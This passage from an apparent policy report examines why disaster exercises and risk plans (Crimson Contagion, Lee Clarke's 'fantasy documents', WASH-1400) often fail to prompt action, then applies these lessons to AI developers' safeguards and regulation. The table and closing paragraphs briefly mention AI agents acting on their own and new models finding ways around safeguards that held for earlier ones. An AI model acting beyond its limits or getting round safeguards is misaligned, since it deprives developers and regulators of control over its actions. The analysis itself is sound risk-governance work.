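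Crimson Contagion, which the US health department ran between January and August 2019, came even closer to what followed. In its scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus from China, and 586,000 Americans died. According to the draft findings, which The New York Times described in March 2020, federal agencies had been unsure who was in charge, states had struggled to get supplies, and the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment. The organisers called for clearer leadership, more money and more domestic manufacturing.

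Very little of this had happened when COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020, the same month the organisers finished their report. No government could have built factories in that time. However, the influenza pandemic of 2009 had already exposed the shortage of masks. The national stockpile handed out tens of millions of them during that pandemic, and nobody had paid to replace them all.

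All three exercises are famous because a disaster followed, so they can't show how often exercises in general lead to action. They do show that a good warning can fail because the officials who hear it lack the money or authority to act, lose staff to more urgent work, or don't act before the disaster strikes.

### Lee Clarke's fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that some plans fail because organisations write them mainly to persuade the public, regulators or themselves that they can control a danger. These "fantasy documents", as he calls them, are most likely where an organisation has almost no experience of a disaster but has to promise that it could cope. Its planners then compare the disaster to something familiar. Planners for Long Island, for example, treated an evacuation after a nuclear accident as a kind of heavy traffic.

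One of Clarke's examples is the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Alaska. Under the plan, equipment would reach a spill within about five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the equipment took more than twice as long because the barge meant to carry it was out of service. The people who wrote such plans may have been honest. Clarke argues that the plans served their purpose as soon as the audience accepted them, so nobody had a strong reason to find out whether they would work.

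His argument fits the summary of WASH-1400 almost perfectly. The summary was written to win over an audience, made claims the data couldn't support, and compared an accident that had never happened with familiar risks. But the argument doesn't fit the rest of the study, which engineers later used to find real weaknesses. The same fault trees supported a reassuring claim in 1975 and better maintenance in the 1990s. The later work had a different purpose and audience, and people could check details directly, such as whether a cabinet was bolted down.

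The pandemic exercises fit Clarke's theory less well. Their organisers delivered bad news, and the British government withheld the Cygnus report until 2020 rather than using it to reassure people. The Global Health Security Index of October 2019 is a better candidate, as it ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world for preparedness. Clarke's theory explains well why organisations produce comforting plans, but honest warnings can also change very little.

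### Which conditions do AI developers meet?

The cases suggest six conditions that make action more likely, but none seems to be enough alone. Two of the conditions are real events and regulators, yet masks were missing despite real events, and nuclear safety issues remained unresolved despite regulators.

| Condition | US nuclear power after 1979 | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever finds a problem can fix it | Yes, at their own plant | Yes, in their own systems |
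| People repeat the exercise | Often | Yes, as new models arrive |
| Records correct the estimates | Yes, for equipment | Partly for safeguards, barely for attackers |
| An outsider can demand evidence and check it | Yes, but made few detailed checks | Only to a limited extent |
| A real failure has shown the danger | Three Mile Island | For AI agents acting on their own, but not for catastrophic misuse |
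| The authors don't need a reassuring answer | Partly | No |

Developers are best placed to meet the first condition. The officials who planned for Hurricane Pam couldn't order Louisiana to hire buses, but an AI company that discovers an unprotected route to its model can close it the same day, as Anthropic did when contractors misused their access. Developers lose this advantage when someone else controls the remedy, such as a rival developer or a company that sells synthetic DNA.

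The lack of records on attackers is a more serious weakness. A developer can test its filters thousands of times a month, much as a nuclear plant tests its generators, and correct its estimate of how often they fail, but it has no similar way to correct an estimate of how many people want to start an epidemic. The nuclear experience therefore supports using risk models to find and rank faults in safeguards, but gives little support for estimating the yearly chance of an attack.

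The last condition in the table is probably the hardest for a company to meet alone. A developer that writes its own risk assessment, like the Atomic Energy Commission in 1972, promotes the technology it is assessing and would like to find it safe. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The EU has parts of this arrangement, but its rules still let companies choose their own limits.

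Even a good AI regulator would have to work much faster than the NRC, which requested the examinations of earthquakes and fires in 1991 and published its final review of them in 2002. That pace was tolerable because reactors run for decades, and so do repairs such as bolting down a cabinet. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and each new model can find ways around safeguards that held for the last one.
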